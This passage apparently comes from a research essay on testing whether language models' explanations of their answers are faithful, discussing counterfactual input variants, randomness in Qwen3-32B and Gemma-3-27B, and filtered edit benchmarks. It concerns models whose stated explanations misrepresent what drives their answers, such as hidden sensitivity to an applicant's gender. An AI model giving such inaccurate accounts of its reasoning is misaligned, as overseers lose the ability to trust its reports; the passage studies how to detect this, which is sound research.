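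Other variants test knowledge that the explanation did not need to include. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights as two grams and one gram. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would need to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was false.

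Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by taking their variants from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. But when two features change together, an investigator cannot tell from a wrong prediction which one the explanation misrepresented. Real records may also lack the unusual combination that the investigator most wants to test.

Randomness also accounts for some of the mismatch. A predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of only 78%, because the model sometimes answers differently. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness explains about a third of the shortfall from 100%. For Gemma-3-27B, it explains about a seventh.

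Tests of explanations also need to be checked. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits what a model knows, so that researchers know which of two explanations is true, and then checks whether a test prefers it. It found shortcomings in existing tests and recommends variants that stay close to normal inputs. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once, gave results that did not repeat, or involved only a vague cause. For one model, this cut the number of test questions from 4,433 to 1,294. Their main findings about prediction were much the same without the filters, so poor variants did not cause those findings.

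Poor variants can't explain the clearest failures either. Swapping two job applicants' genders or moving a television show to the end of a list produces an ordinary question.
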